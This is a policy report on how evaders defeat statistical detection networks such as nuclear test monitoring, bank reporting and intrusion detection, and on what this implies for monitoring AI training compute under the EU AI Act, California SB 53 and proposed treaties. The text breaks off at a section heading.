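# How evaders defeat statistical detection networks, and what that implies for monitoring AI computing power

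## Detection networks and the rules on computing power

A detection network is a set of instruments, or of people required to report, that an authority uses to look for rare forbidden activity among a great deal of permitted activity. Examples include seismometers that record underground nuclear tests, banks that report unusual payments, and the systems companies run on their own computers to find intruders. Researchers and some governments have recently considered adding a network for the computing power that goes into artificial intelligence (AI) models. In this report, "monitor" means the party that looks for the forbidden activity, and "evader" means the party that hides it.

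Evaders and monitors of the older networks have been responding to each other for decades. Nobody has yet run a compute-monitoring network against a determined evader, so much of what we can say about how well one would work comes from comparison with the older networks.

### One choice, made over and over

The monitor must decide whether each seismic record, payment or stretch of traffic shows forbidden activity. It can never be quite certain, because readings vary even when nothing forbidden is happening. Lorries and surf shake the ground, and honest shopkeepers deposit odd sums of cash. This variation is the background noise, and the signal is whatever the forbidden activity adds to it. The monitor sets an alarm threshold and investigates any reading above it. It can still flag innocent activity, which is a false alarm, or let forbidden activity pass, which is a miss.

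An invented example shows how reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A sensor gives one reading a day. On quiet days the readings follow a bell curve with an average of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. Forbidden activity raises the average by 4 units, to 14, and doesn't change the spread.

| Alarm line | False alarms in a year of quiet days | Chance of missing a violation |
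|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58 | 16% |
| 13 | 24 | 31% |
| 14 | 8 | 50% |
| 16 | one every two years | 84% |

With the same sensor, a monitor with the staff to investigate 58 false alarms a year catches five violations in six, while a monitor that can tolerate only one false alarm every two years catches one in six. The best alarm threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The share of alarms that are real depends on both the threshold and the base rate, which is the share of all watched cases that are violations.

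The alarm line is a setting, whereas the detection threshold is the weakest signal that the network can reliably pick out from the background. If "reliably" means nine times in ten and the alarm line is at 14, the detection threshold in the example is about 6.6 units. The 4-unit signal is well below that, but the monitor still catches it half the time. An evader who has to repeat the activity on five separate days escapes detection on all five only about 3% of the time, provided the noise is independent from day to day.

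A reporting threshold, by contrast, is the size above which the law requires someone to declare an activity. Lawmakers choose it, and it may be far above or far below what any instrument can detect.

### Three networks and four ways past them

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. Analysts must pick out possible nuclear explosions from the many earthquakes and mine blasts that the stations also record. The network is operating, although the treaty has never entered into force.

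Rules against money laundering use banks as sensors. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 and separately report activity it finds suspicious, even when the sums are smaller.

Intrusion detection systems are programs that inspect the traffic on a computer network. Some compare it with patterns from known attacks. Others measure how far it departs from a statistical model of normal traffic and raise an alarm when the departure exceeds a set threshold. This second kind works in almost the same way as the invented sensor above.

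Evaders have come up with a great many tricks against these networks, but four ideas cover most of them.

The evader can weaken the signal. The classic method is decoupling, or setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy becomes seismic waves. In the invented example, halving the signal from 4 units to 2 raises the chance of a miss from 50% to 84% with the line at 14.

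Masking leaves the signal at full strength and hides it in a background signal of similar or larger size, such as an earthquake. If the scatter of the background doubles, a monitor who won't accept more false alarms has to raise the line from 14 to 18, and the chance of a miss is again 84%. Doubling the scatter helps an evader as much as halving the signal because only the ratio of signal to scatter matters.

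Splitting an activity into parts can defeat legal reporting thresholds as well as statistical alarms. In the legal case, called structuring, each part stays under the threshold, so nobody has to declare any of them. Against the invented sensor, an evader might spread the 4 units over four days. The chance that at least one day crosses the line at 14 is 24%, compared with 50% when everything happens on one day. Quiet weather alone would produce an alarm in 9% of such four-day stretches. A monitor who adds the four readings together and accepts the same rate of false alarms catches the violation 36% of the time. Adding the readings therefore recovers part of the lost chance of detection, but only for a monitor who knows which readings belong together.

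Mimicry means shaping forbidden activity so that a detector classifies it as normal. A sensor that measures only one quantity leaves little room for this, but real detectors weigh many features at once, and an evader who matches the features of normal activity can leave a large signal unhidden. A money launderer does this by running the money through a shop with real customers. Mimicry usually limits what the evader can do, since the launderer can only bank as much as such a shop might plausibly earn.

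### What a training run is and how to count it

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text or images, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch. Training takes more computation than any other part of building a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write that large-scale training often requires thousands of specialised chips in one big data centre that uses a lot of power.

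The size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOPs per second measure the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse the total with the rate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of US state bills by a Washington think tank, describes the FLOP limits in those bills as operations per second, which would turn a limit on training runs into a limit on machines.

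There are two common ways to estimate the total. One uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with a billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations (FLOP). A model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, takes about 10^25.

The other way starts from the hardware, and it shows why large training runs are hard to do in a small space. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip would need about 800 years for a run of 10^25 FLOP. To finish in three months, a developer would need some 3,200 chips, or some 32,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, counting cooling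 and the rest of the server, the larger run would draw about 45 megawatts continuously. These are round figures, and newer chips do several times more work, which is why people express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

The chips also have to exchange results throughout the run, so developers usually put them close together. Distributed training, in which one run is split across several sites, is also possible.

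The case for monitoring compute rests mainly on that physical bulk. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas somebody has to make, ship, house and power chips. Sastry and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" for this reason. But outsiders can most easily detect data centres, which do other work besides training models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that once a model is in use, answering its users can take several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training it did. A large power draw is therefore a sign of large computation, but it doesn't show whether any of that computation is training.

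There is also no agreed standard for what to include in a model's computing total. Many published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, which is the main pass over a large and general body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. Until the law specifies what to count, two developers with identical models could report different totals in good faith, and a legal limit will mean little.

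A fixed limit also becomes outdated for two reasons. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a limit that once singled out a few models comes to cover many. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates this gain to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need about 6 × 10^24. An evader who wants a particular ability, and does not need to keep up with the leaders, can therefore wait until reaching it takes less compute than the limit.

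### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lower of the two main limits now in force. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold, and can also decide to class a model below it as having systemic risk. The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

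Providers count the computing power they use themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or of learning that a model will reach it. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model should not receive the label. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, which the Commission interprets broadly enough to include some internal uses. A developer who trains a model abroad and keeps both the model and its effects out of the EU does not have to notify the Commission.

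Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), officials can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The unit that evaluates models is small, with 36 people according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The technical documentation that providers must keep covers both computing resources and energy consumption, so an official could at least check one against the other, although both figures come from the same company.

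California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release one and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

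The transparency report does not have to state the amount of training compute. The 10^26 threshold determines who must comply, but each developer works out for itself whether it exceeds that threshold. The legislature evidently saw this difficulty, because it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether "parties other than the frontier developer" could verify who falls under them.

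*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the Californian approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies gain the power to check the claims. Those checks cover risks and precautions, but do not include counting operations inside a data centre.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. According to CSIS, Illinois requires outside evaluation of models, which is optional in California. An outside evaluator can learn a good deal about what a finished model does by testing it, but will not find a model that the developer never mentioned.

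The United States had a federal rule on computing power until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. President Biden had issued the order in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and it required reports on computing clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. By the arithmetic above, such a cluster has about 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 run in a month. Ansari takes the order as proof that reporting by cloud companies is workable in practice, but an order that lasted under fifteen months is weak support for that claim. Ansari also concedes that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate or complete if a company wanted to deceive.

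Nothing binding has replaced it. According to CSIS, the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. A draft bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but St. George reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). Britain relies on agreements with developers, who let its AI Security Institute test models before release.

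According to Ansari, the European, American and British arrangements all rely on compute figures from the developers themselves, and no government has set up an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding undisclosed runs. In the example of the invented sensor, this would be like having the evader take the reading and submit it. Such rules can still work on companies that fear fines or being reported by their own employees. California protects whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for them. For now, those employees are the closest thing in either regime to a sensor that the developer does not control.

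### What exists only on paper

Some proposals would apply reporting requirements to data centres rather than models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a November bill under which AI data centres above 50 megawatts would report their environmental footprint to the US Environmental Protection Agency every year. The bill is not meant to catch hidden training runs, but a 50-megawatt site could hold about 36,000 H100s and complete a 10^26 run in under three months. If the bill passed, the agency would have a list of many of the American sites large enough for such a run, though it would again rely on operators to report accurately.

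Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a far stricter scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that no state has adopted. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European limit and a hundredth of the Californian one. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept oversight of them, and any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would be monitored. Sixteen such chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

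| Rule or proposal | Size limit | What follows above the limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Provider notifies the Commission and manages risks | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developer publishes reports and discloses incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Developers and cluster operators report to the government | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
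| Barragán and Beyer bill | 50-megawatt data centre | Operator files a yearly environmental report | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty draft | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP; clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Oversight from 10^22, ban above 10^24, monitoring of clusters | Proposal |

A treaty of this sort could not rely on self-reporting, because each state would suspect the others of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitor's task into two parts. The monitor must confirm that the chips in declared data centres did what their owner claims, and it must establish that there are no undeclared data centres or large, scattered collections of chips that could do the same work. The paper considers several ways to do this, including security features in the chips, sensors attached to them, and interviews with staff. Baker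 and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

Ansari graded 20 hardware-based mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, an estimate cited by Ansari is that counting operations on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. The proposals also differ greatly in what a monitor would have to detect. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for months, while the treaty draft starts at 17 chips.

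## Deciding what must be caught, how soon and how surely

A network that reliably finds thousands of chips running for months may be useless for finding 17. Even with its alarm line fixed at 14, the hypothetical sensor from the previous section catches anywhere from 16% to 97% of violations, depending on their size and how many days they last. So before anyone can judge whether a network works, somebody has to decide what the smallest violation that matters is, how soon the monitor must find it, and what chance of finding it is high enough. These are choices about harm and politics that better instruments won't settle.

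### How nuclear inspectors fix the three numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civil nuclear plants into weapons. Its unit for the smallest violation that matters is the "significant quantity", which the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in processing.

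The time limit is based on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists these estimates and the agency's goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Diverted material | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
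| The same materials as fresh oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals follow the estimates fairly well, except for metal. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the bomb parts ready about three weeks before the deadline, although it would still have to assemble them.

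For checks that rely on measuring and counting material, the 2001 edition gives a detection probability of 90% where the agency wants a high level and 20% where a low level is enough. The agency usually keeps the false alarm rate at 5% or less. To account for evaders who split a diversion into small parts, it applies the quantity goal to the total missing over an accounting period. A state that removes a little at a time is therefore still in violation once the total reaches a significant quantity.

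The compute rules now in force set a size limit, but no target for how soon or how surely an authority should detect a run above it. The size limit is also less stable than its nuclear counterpart, the IAEA's "significant quantity". The IAEA listed the same significant quantities in 2001 and 2022, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics. The amount of computation that a dangerous model needs keeps falling as algorithms improve.

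### "Effective" verification

The people who negotiated limits on American and Soviet missiles argued about the same choices in openly political terms. Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), a book from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traces how American officials' demands changed. In the 1960s and 1970s they wanted "adequate" verification, and held that small changes in already huge arsenals made no military difference. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification and saw value in even a marginal advantage, so smaller violations mattered to it. Three earlier administrations had reported excellent compliance with the SALT missile agreements, but Reagan's rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

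Krass concludes that the only standard that can keep a verification system working is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposes a similar test for an "effectively verifiable" treaty, based on whether the monitor's ability to detect exceeds the evader's ability to hide, whether the injured side has remedies that could reverse the damage in time, and how well the other parties have kept earlier agreements.

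A government can also start with the detection network, estimate the most that could escape it, and compare that with the amount it is prepared to tolerate. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) tries to estimate the largest undeclared stockpile that could go undetected. For nuclear warheads the comparison is discouraging, because a house-sized building could hold hundreds of them.

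### When the risk of being caught deters

Neither approach shows how high the chance of detection should be. One way to choose it is to find the chance that would deter the evader. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which a monitor decides how to inspect and an evader decides whether to comply, each expecting the other to act in its own interest. The American arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies in the early 1960s.

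*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who never buys a ticket pays a fine only when inspected, so fare dodging stops being worthwhile once the chance of inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that threshold is 5%.

The general version needs only two quantities. The gain is what the evader wins if nobody notices, and the penalty is how much worse off than an honest party the evader ends up if caught. If complying is worth zero and P is the chance of being caught, a violation is worth on average

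(1 − P) × gain − P × penalty.

This is negative, and a rational evader holds back, when

P > gain / (gain + penalty).

Suppose an evader gains 3 if it isn't caught and loses 1 if it is. At a 60% chance of being caught, the expected value of violating is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the evader goes ahead. The expected value falls to zero at 75% and to −0.6 at 90%. The monitor must therefore have a more than 75% chance of catching the evader to deter it.

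| Gain as a multiple of the penalty | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The condition comes from Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified* (1996), and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies it to hidden AI training. Under this condition, the size of the penalty matters as much as the quality of the sensors. The highest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If a developer had nothing else to lose and expected to gain $100 million from breaking the law, it would take a 99% chance of being caught to deter it. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in sales, so a 25% chance would be enough to deter it from breaking the law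 for a gain of €100 million.

False alarms raise the requirement slightly, because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest party has a 5% chance of a false alarm that lowers its payoff by 0.5, the 75% requirement in the example rises to about 75.6%.

They also create a commitment problem. If everyone complies, inspections produce nothing but false alarms, so the monitor is tempted to stop inspecting, and an evader who foresees this has a reason to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, compliance becomes stable if the monitor credibly announces in advance how strictly it will inspect. Krass, however, thinks that leaving a potential violator unsure of what the other side can detect can help deter cheating. A monitor could publish its commitment to inspect while keeping the limits of its instruments secret.

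### Where the condition fails

Under this formula, the required chance of detection approaches certainty when the evader thinks the gain would be decisive. A government that believes a hidden model would give it lasting military superiority, for example, might value the gain at hundreds of times any sanction. Parshall advises raising the detection goal for such an evader, and calculates that going from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many random inspections. That increase would help deter an evader who values the gain at 50 times the penalty, but not one who values it at 500 times.

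The penalty may also be impossible to enforce. With a penalty of zero, the formula requires a 100% chance of detection. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh the gain. He distinguished between responses that only restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement and responses that go further. If the injured country stops at the first kind, a caught evader may lose very little. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls effective response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

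Complying may also be worth less than zero, because a state that expects its rival to cheat may think it will lose by staying honest. In the example with a gain of 3 and a penalty of 1, an expected loss of 0.5 from complying raises the required chance of detection from 75% to 87.5%. If the expected loss is 1, only certain detection deters cheating. A network that gives each side confidence in the other's compliance can therefore deter cheating with a lower chance of detection.

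In all these cases, the evader's decision depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught. In Munich, regular fare dodgers often recognised inspectors before their tickets could be checked, so the real risk was lower than the number of inspections suggested. An evader who knows where a network has gaps has the same advantage. Evaders can also overestimate the network, and they will then hold back when the formula predicts cheating.

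The simple formula also assumes that a caught evader keeps nothing, which is often untrue if detection comes late. In another of Avenhaus's models, the gain grows with the time before detection. Suppose the gain is 3 per year, the penalty is 1, and an inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. An evader who starts on the first day still comes out ahead by 2, because the gain exceeds the penalty after four months. Adding one perfect inspection during the year would not deter this evader, because in this model the penalty would have to be at least half the yearly gain, or 1.5. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection games, uses the term "critical time" for the longest a violation can go undetected if the agreement is to achieve its purpose.

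### The longest training run worth starting

For a hidden training run, the critical time depends partly on how long the run lasts. An evader could in principle leave a few chips running for decades, but others who started later with better equipment would overtake the evader. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues turned this observation into a formula in *The longest training run* (2022).

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date two years away. Waiting a month before buying chips costs one twenty-fourth of the computing time, or about 4%. In return the developer gets better chips, better algorithms and perhaps a larger budget. If these together improve by 10% a month, waiting is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the share of time lost equals the improvement gained, which happens when the time left is

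T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous yearly growth rates of computation per dollar, software efficiency and spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so software that becomes three times as efficient every year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Rahman calculated T for recent conditions and for a world under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

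| | Recent growth per year | Rate | Growth per year under the treaty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.37× | 0.31 | 1.06× | 0.06 |
| Software efficiency | 3× | 1.10 | 1.5× | 0.41 |
| Spending | 3.5× | 1.25 | 1.03× | 0.03 |
| Sum, before rounding | | 2.67 | | 0.49 |
| Longest useful run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

The recent figures are estimated from data, but the treaty figures are assumptions that Rahman chose after corresponding with the treaty's drafters. The two-year result depends heavily on the assumption that the treaty would slow software progress. If it slowed hardware and spending but software kept improving threefold a year, T would be only about 10 months.

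The estimate of 4.5 months may be too short even for present conditions. Epoch AI, the research group that published the original formula, now leaves out spending growth, arguing that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. That gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Under the treaty, the same change lengthens T only from 24 months to 26.

People also disagree about whether developers behave as the formula predicts. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares its predictions with developers' actual practice. In reply, a defender of the formula conceded that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the disadvantage of releasing later, but still expected about a year to be a rough upper limit while progress remains this fast. The formula is best read as a rough ceiling on the length of a training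 run.

### What this means for the monitor's deadline

A longer maximum run length gives the monitor more chances to find a run that lasts that long. Suppose the goal is a 75% chance of detection before the run ends, and the chance of detection is the same each month and independent of other months. A 4.5-month run then requires a monthly chance of about 27%, while a two-year run requires only about 5.5%.

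But the evader can use the extra time to make the operation smaller. By the previous section's arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 21,000 H100s to finish in 4.5 months, but about 3,900 to finish in two years. A treaty that slows progress therefore gives the monitor more time, but the signal it has to find is weaker.

Rahman recognises both effects and expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs. Which effect is stronger depends on how the risk of detection grows with size. If the monthly risk is proportional to the number of chips, the two effects cancel, and short and long runs carry the same total risk. If the main danger is an informer who knows about the whole project, a small operation may be almost as exposed each month as a large one, which favours short runs. A sensor with a detection threshold favours long runs, since an operation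 small enough to stay below the threshold may run for two years with little risk from that sensor.

The monitor can't just use T as its deadline, because an evader with enough chips can finish much sooner. The 3,200 H100s that need three months to perform 10^25 FLOP would pass the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 in nine days. Under the IAEA's approach, the monitor would set its deadline by taking the shortest plausible run for the violation in question and subtracting the time needed to respond. For a nine-day run, the monitor would probably have to find the chips before training starts.

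Parshall uses a two-year window for discovery and justifies it by how fast finished work loses value. At the growth rates assumed under the treaty, a model completed two years ago would have about 37% of the effective computation of a new leading run. This measure is reasonable for an evader who wants to stay ahead of rivals, but not for one who wants a model with a particular dangerous ability. The model will still have that ability in two years, and by then there may be many copies, so finding the run even a month after it ends may be too late.

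## Nuclear tests: weakened signals and signals lost in background noise

A nuclear test is over in a fraction of a second, so monitors can't interrupt it. They can only record the traces and work out afterwards what caused them. Negotiators usually express the smallest violation that matters as a yield, the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The designers of the International Monitoring System aimed to detect tests down to about one kiloton, although the treaty doesn't set that figure.

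### An untried idea in the test-ban talks

By 1958 the nuclear powers were ready to pause testing, and a Conference of Experts in Geneva outlined a monitoring system for a complete ban. It combined checks for radioactivity with seismometers inside the countries that joined. Pierce Corden writes in a 2013 article on the test ban that later investigations found underground tests harder to monitor than the experts had expected. Decoupling, which scientists first proposed in 1959, made monitoring harder still. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the United States presented the idea in its talks with Britain and the Soviet Union.

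Nobody tried decoupling with a nuclear device until seven years later, but the idea still worried the negotiators, because a monitor has to plan for what an evader might do. In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations on Soviet territory and on inspections of suspicious events, and the talks failed. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal. It set up no international monitoring network, so each side relied on its own instruments.

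Negotiators left underground tests, the only kind a cavity could help hide, out of the partial ban, and did not agree on a complete ban until 1996. Corden does not claim that decoupling alone blocked a complete ban, and underground tests were also hard to monitor for other reasons.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, rock tightly surrounds the device. The explosion melts and crushes the nearest rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the device sits in a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside. The gas pushes on the walls, but they spring back instead of breaking, so the seismic waves are much weaker.

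Seismologists measure the effect with a decoupling factor, which is the true yield divided by the yield of an ordinary test that would produce the same waves. A 1-kiloton test with a factor of 10 looks like a 100-ton test. The factor has a limit, because once the cavity is big enough that its walls no longer break, enlarging it doesn't weaken the waves further. The necessary volume also grows in proportion to the yield.

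Stations measure the strength of a signal as a magnitude. For small explosions in regions where seismic waves travel well, a common formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A tenfold reduction in the signal therefore lowers the magnitude by 1, and a seventyfold reduction lowers it by about 1.85.

The figure of 70 comes from two American explosions in Mississippi. Salmon, an ordinary explosion of 5.3 kilotons in 1964, left a cavity in which testers set off Sterling, a device of 0.38 kilotons, in 1966. Because both explosions happened in the same place, seismologists could estimate the cavity's effect by comparing their waves and allowing for Salmon's 14 times larger yield. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the reduction as a factor of 70, plus or minus 8. Sterling's waves were as weak as those of an ordinary explosion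 of 5.4 tons. By the formula above, the cavity lowered Sterling's magnitude from 4.0 to 2.2.

This was a large reduction, but smaller than the factor of about 125 calculated just before the test. A reanalysis of the data found that Sterling was nearly fully decoupled, and that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor above about 70.

The Soviet Union carried out a much larger test in 1976, setting off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity left by an earlier 64-kiloton explosion. Even that cavity was too small to decouple the test fully, and it reduced the signal only by a factor of 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test, and according to news reports at the time, analysts promptly recognised it as a decoupled nuclear test. Two computer models adjusted to match Sterling predict a reduction by a factor of 50 to 65 for the Soviet test, which is about four times too high.

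Other evidence is scarce. The United States set off a small nuclear device in a cavity in 1985, but seismologists disagree about how much the cavity reduced the signal. Tests with small chemical explosions in harder, more common rock have reduced the signal by factors of 20 to 40, but nobody knows how well those results apply to nuclear devices. An evader would therefore have to plan from two well-measured nuclear tests whose reduction factors differ about fivefold.

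The National Research Council uses this record to reject the often repeated claim that decoupling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test and so escape the network. It says that nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton test, and that even if someone could, the network would detect the one-kiloton signal with high confidence.

### Hiding among mine blasts

Mining companies in the United States set off about 30 blasts a day that use more than 50 tons of explosive, and several a month reach a kiloton. In the early 1990s, some experts feared that signals from these blasts would overwhelm a test-ban network.

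Miners want to break rock with as little shaking as possible, so they divide a large blast into many small charges and fire them in sequence, over tens of seconds in the biggest blasts. A 1998 survey of blasting in the former Soviet Union found that this typically made the signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size. A nuclear device releases all its energy at once, so its signal stands out from those of the small charges.

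In a 1993 study, a seismologist named Smith compared records of single explosions with records of mine blasts, looking for features that would reveal a single explosion hidden within a blast. He concluded that the hidden explosion could be no more than 10% of the total. Applying this rule to the largest routine mine signals, the National Research Council estimated that a mine could mask 20 to 60 tons. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the Council allows for "a few hundred tons" or less, so the limit is not precise, but both figures are well below a kiloton.

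Few mines offer even that much cover. In a worldwide bulletin of seismic events for 2007 and 2008, the Council's seismologists found six regions with routine blasts above magnitude 3.5. They identified the blasts by their timing, since all of them happened in daylight, whereas earthquakes happen at any hour. Frequent blasting in these regions gives an evader background signals to hide among, but it also gives the monitor an archive of normal blasts to compare with anything new. Surface blasts also send low-frequency sound through the air, which a deep, well-sealed explosion does not, so sound sensors help show how much of a blast was underground.

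### Hiding under an earthquake

An earthquake can be far stronger than any mine blast, but both academy committees dismissed the idea of hiding a test behind one. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so the evader would have to prepare a test and then wait months or years for a suitable earthquake. When one came, he would have only minutes to judge it and fire. The 2012 committee also argued that modern stations could separate the two signals by their frequencies and directions, especially if one station was near the explosion.

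Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested the argument about signals. Very few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so they made their own. They scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and inserted them into real data from a seismic array, a group of sensors that work together. Some of those data contained only background noise, and some contained earthquakes. They then ran a detector that looks for close matches between incoming data and the recording of a known explosion.

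*Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (Seismological Society of America, 2025) reports that a detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time in ordinary noise, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake happened within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion. Overlapping waves can also hide the small earthquakes in a swarm. Their detection rate fell from 92% to 16%, so seismologists may be undercounting them.

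These results show that the committee was too confident about separating the signals, at least for very small explosions. But 1.7 tons is less than a fiftieth of the smallest explosion that the worldwide network could reliably detect across much of the northern hemisphere in 2007. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) adds two conditions for hiding an explosion: it must be so small that only one array can detect it, and it must not leak radioactive material.

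An evader would also have to time the explosion close to an earthquake, a problem the study doesn't solve. Suppose a region has ten suitable earthquakes a day, and each masks explosions for 100 seconds before and after it. Explosions would then be masked for about 2% of the day. Firing at a random moment would lower the average chance of detection only from 97% to about 96%, and an evader who waited for an earthquake would have to fire within 100 seconds. A swarm of earthquakes could mask more of the day. Carmichael points out that the area around North Korea's test site has more small earthquakes than researchers first realised, but he thinks an earthquake is unlikely to hide a test completely, because monitors also look for other evidence.

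### More stations and nearer ones

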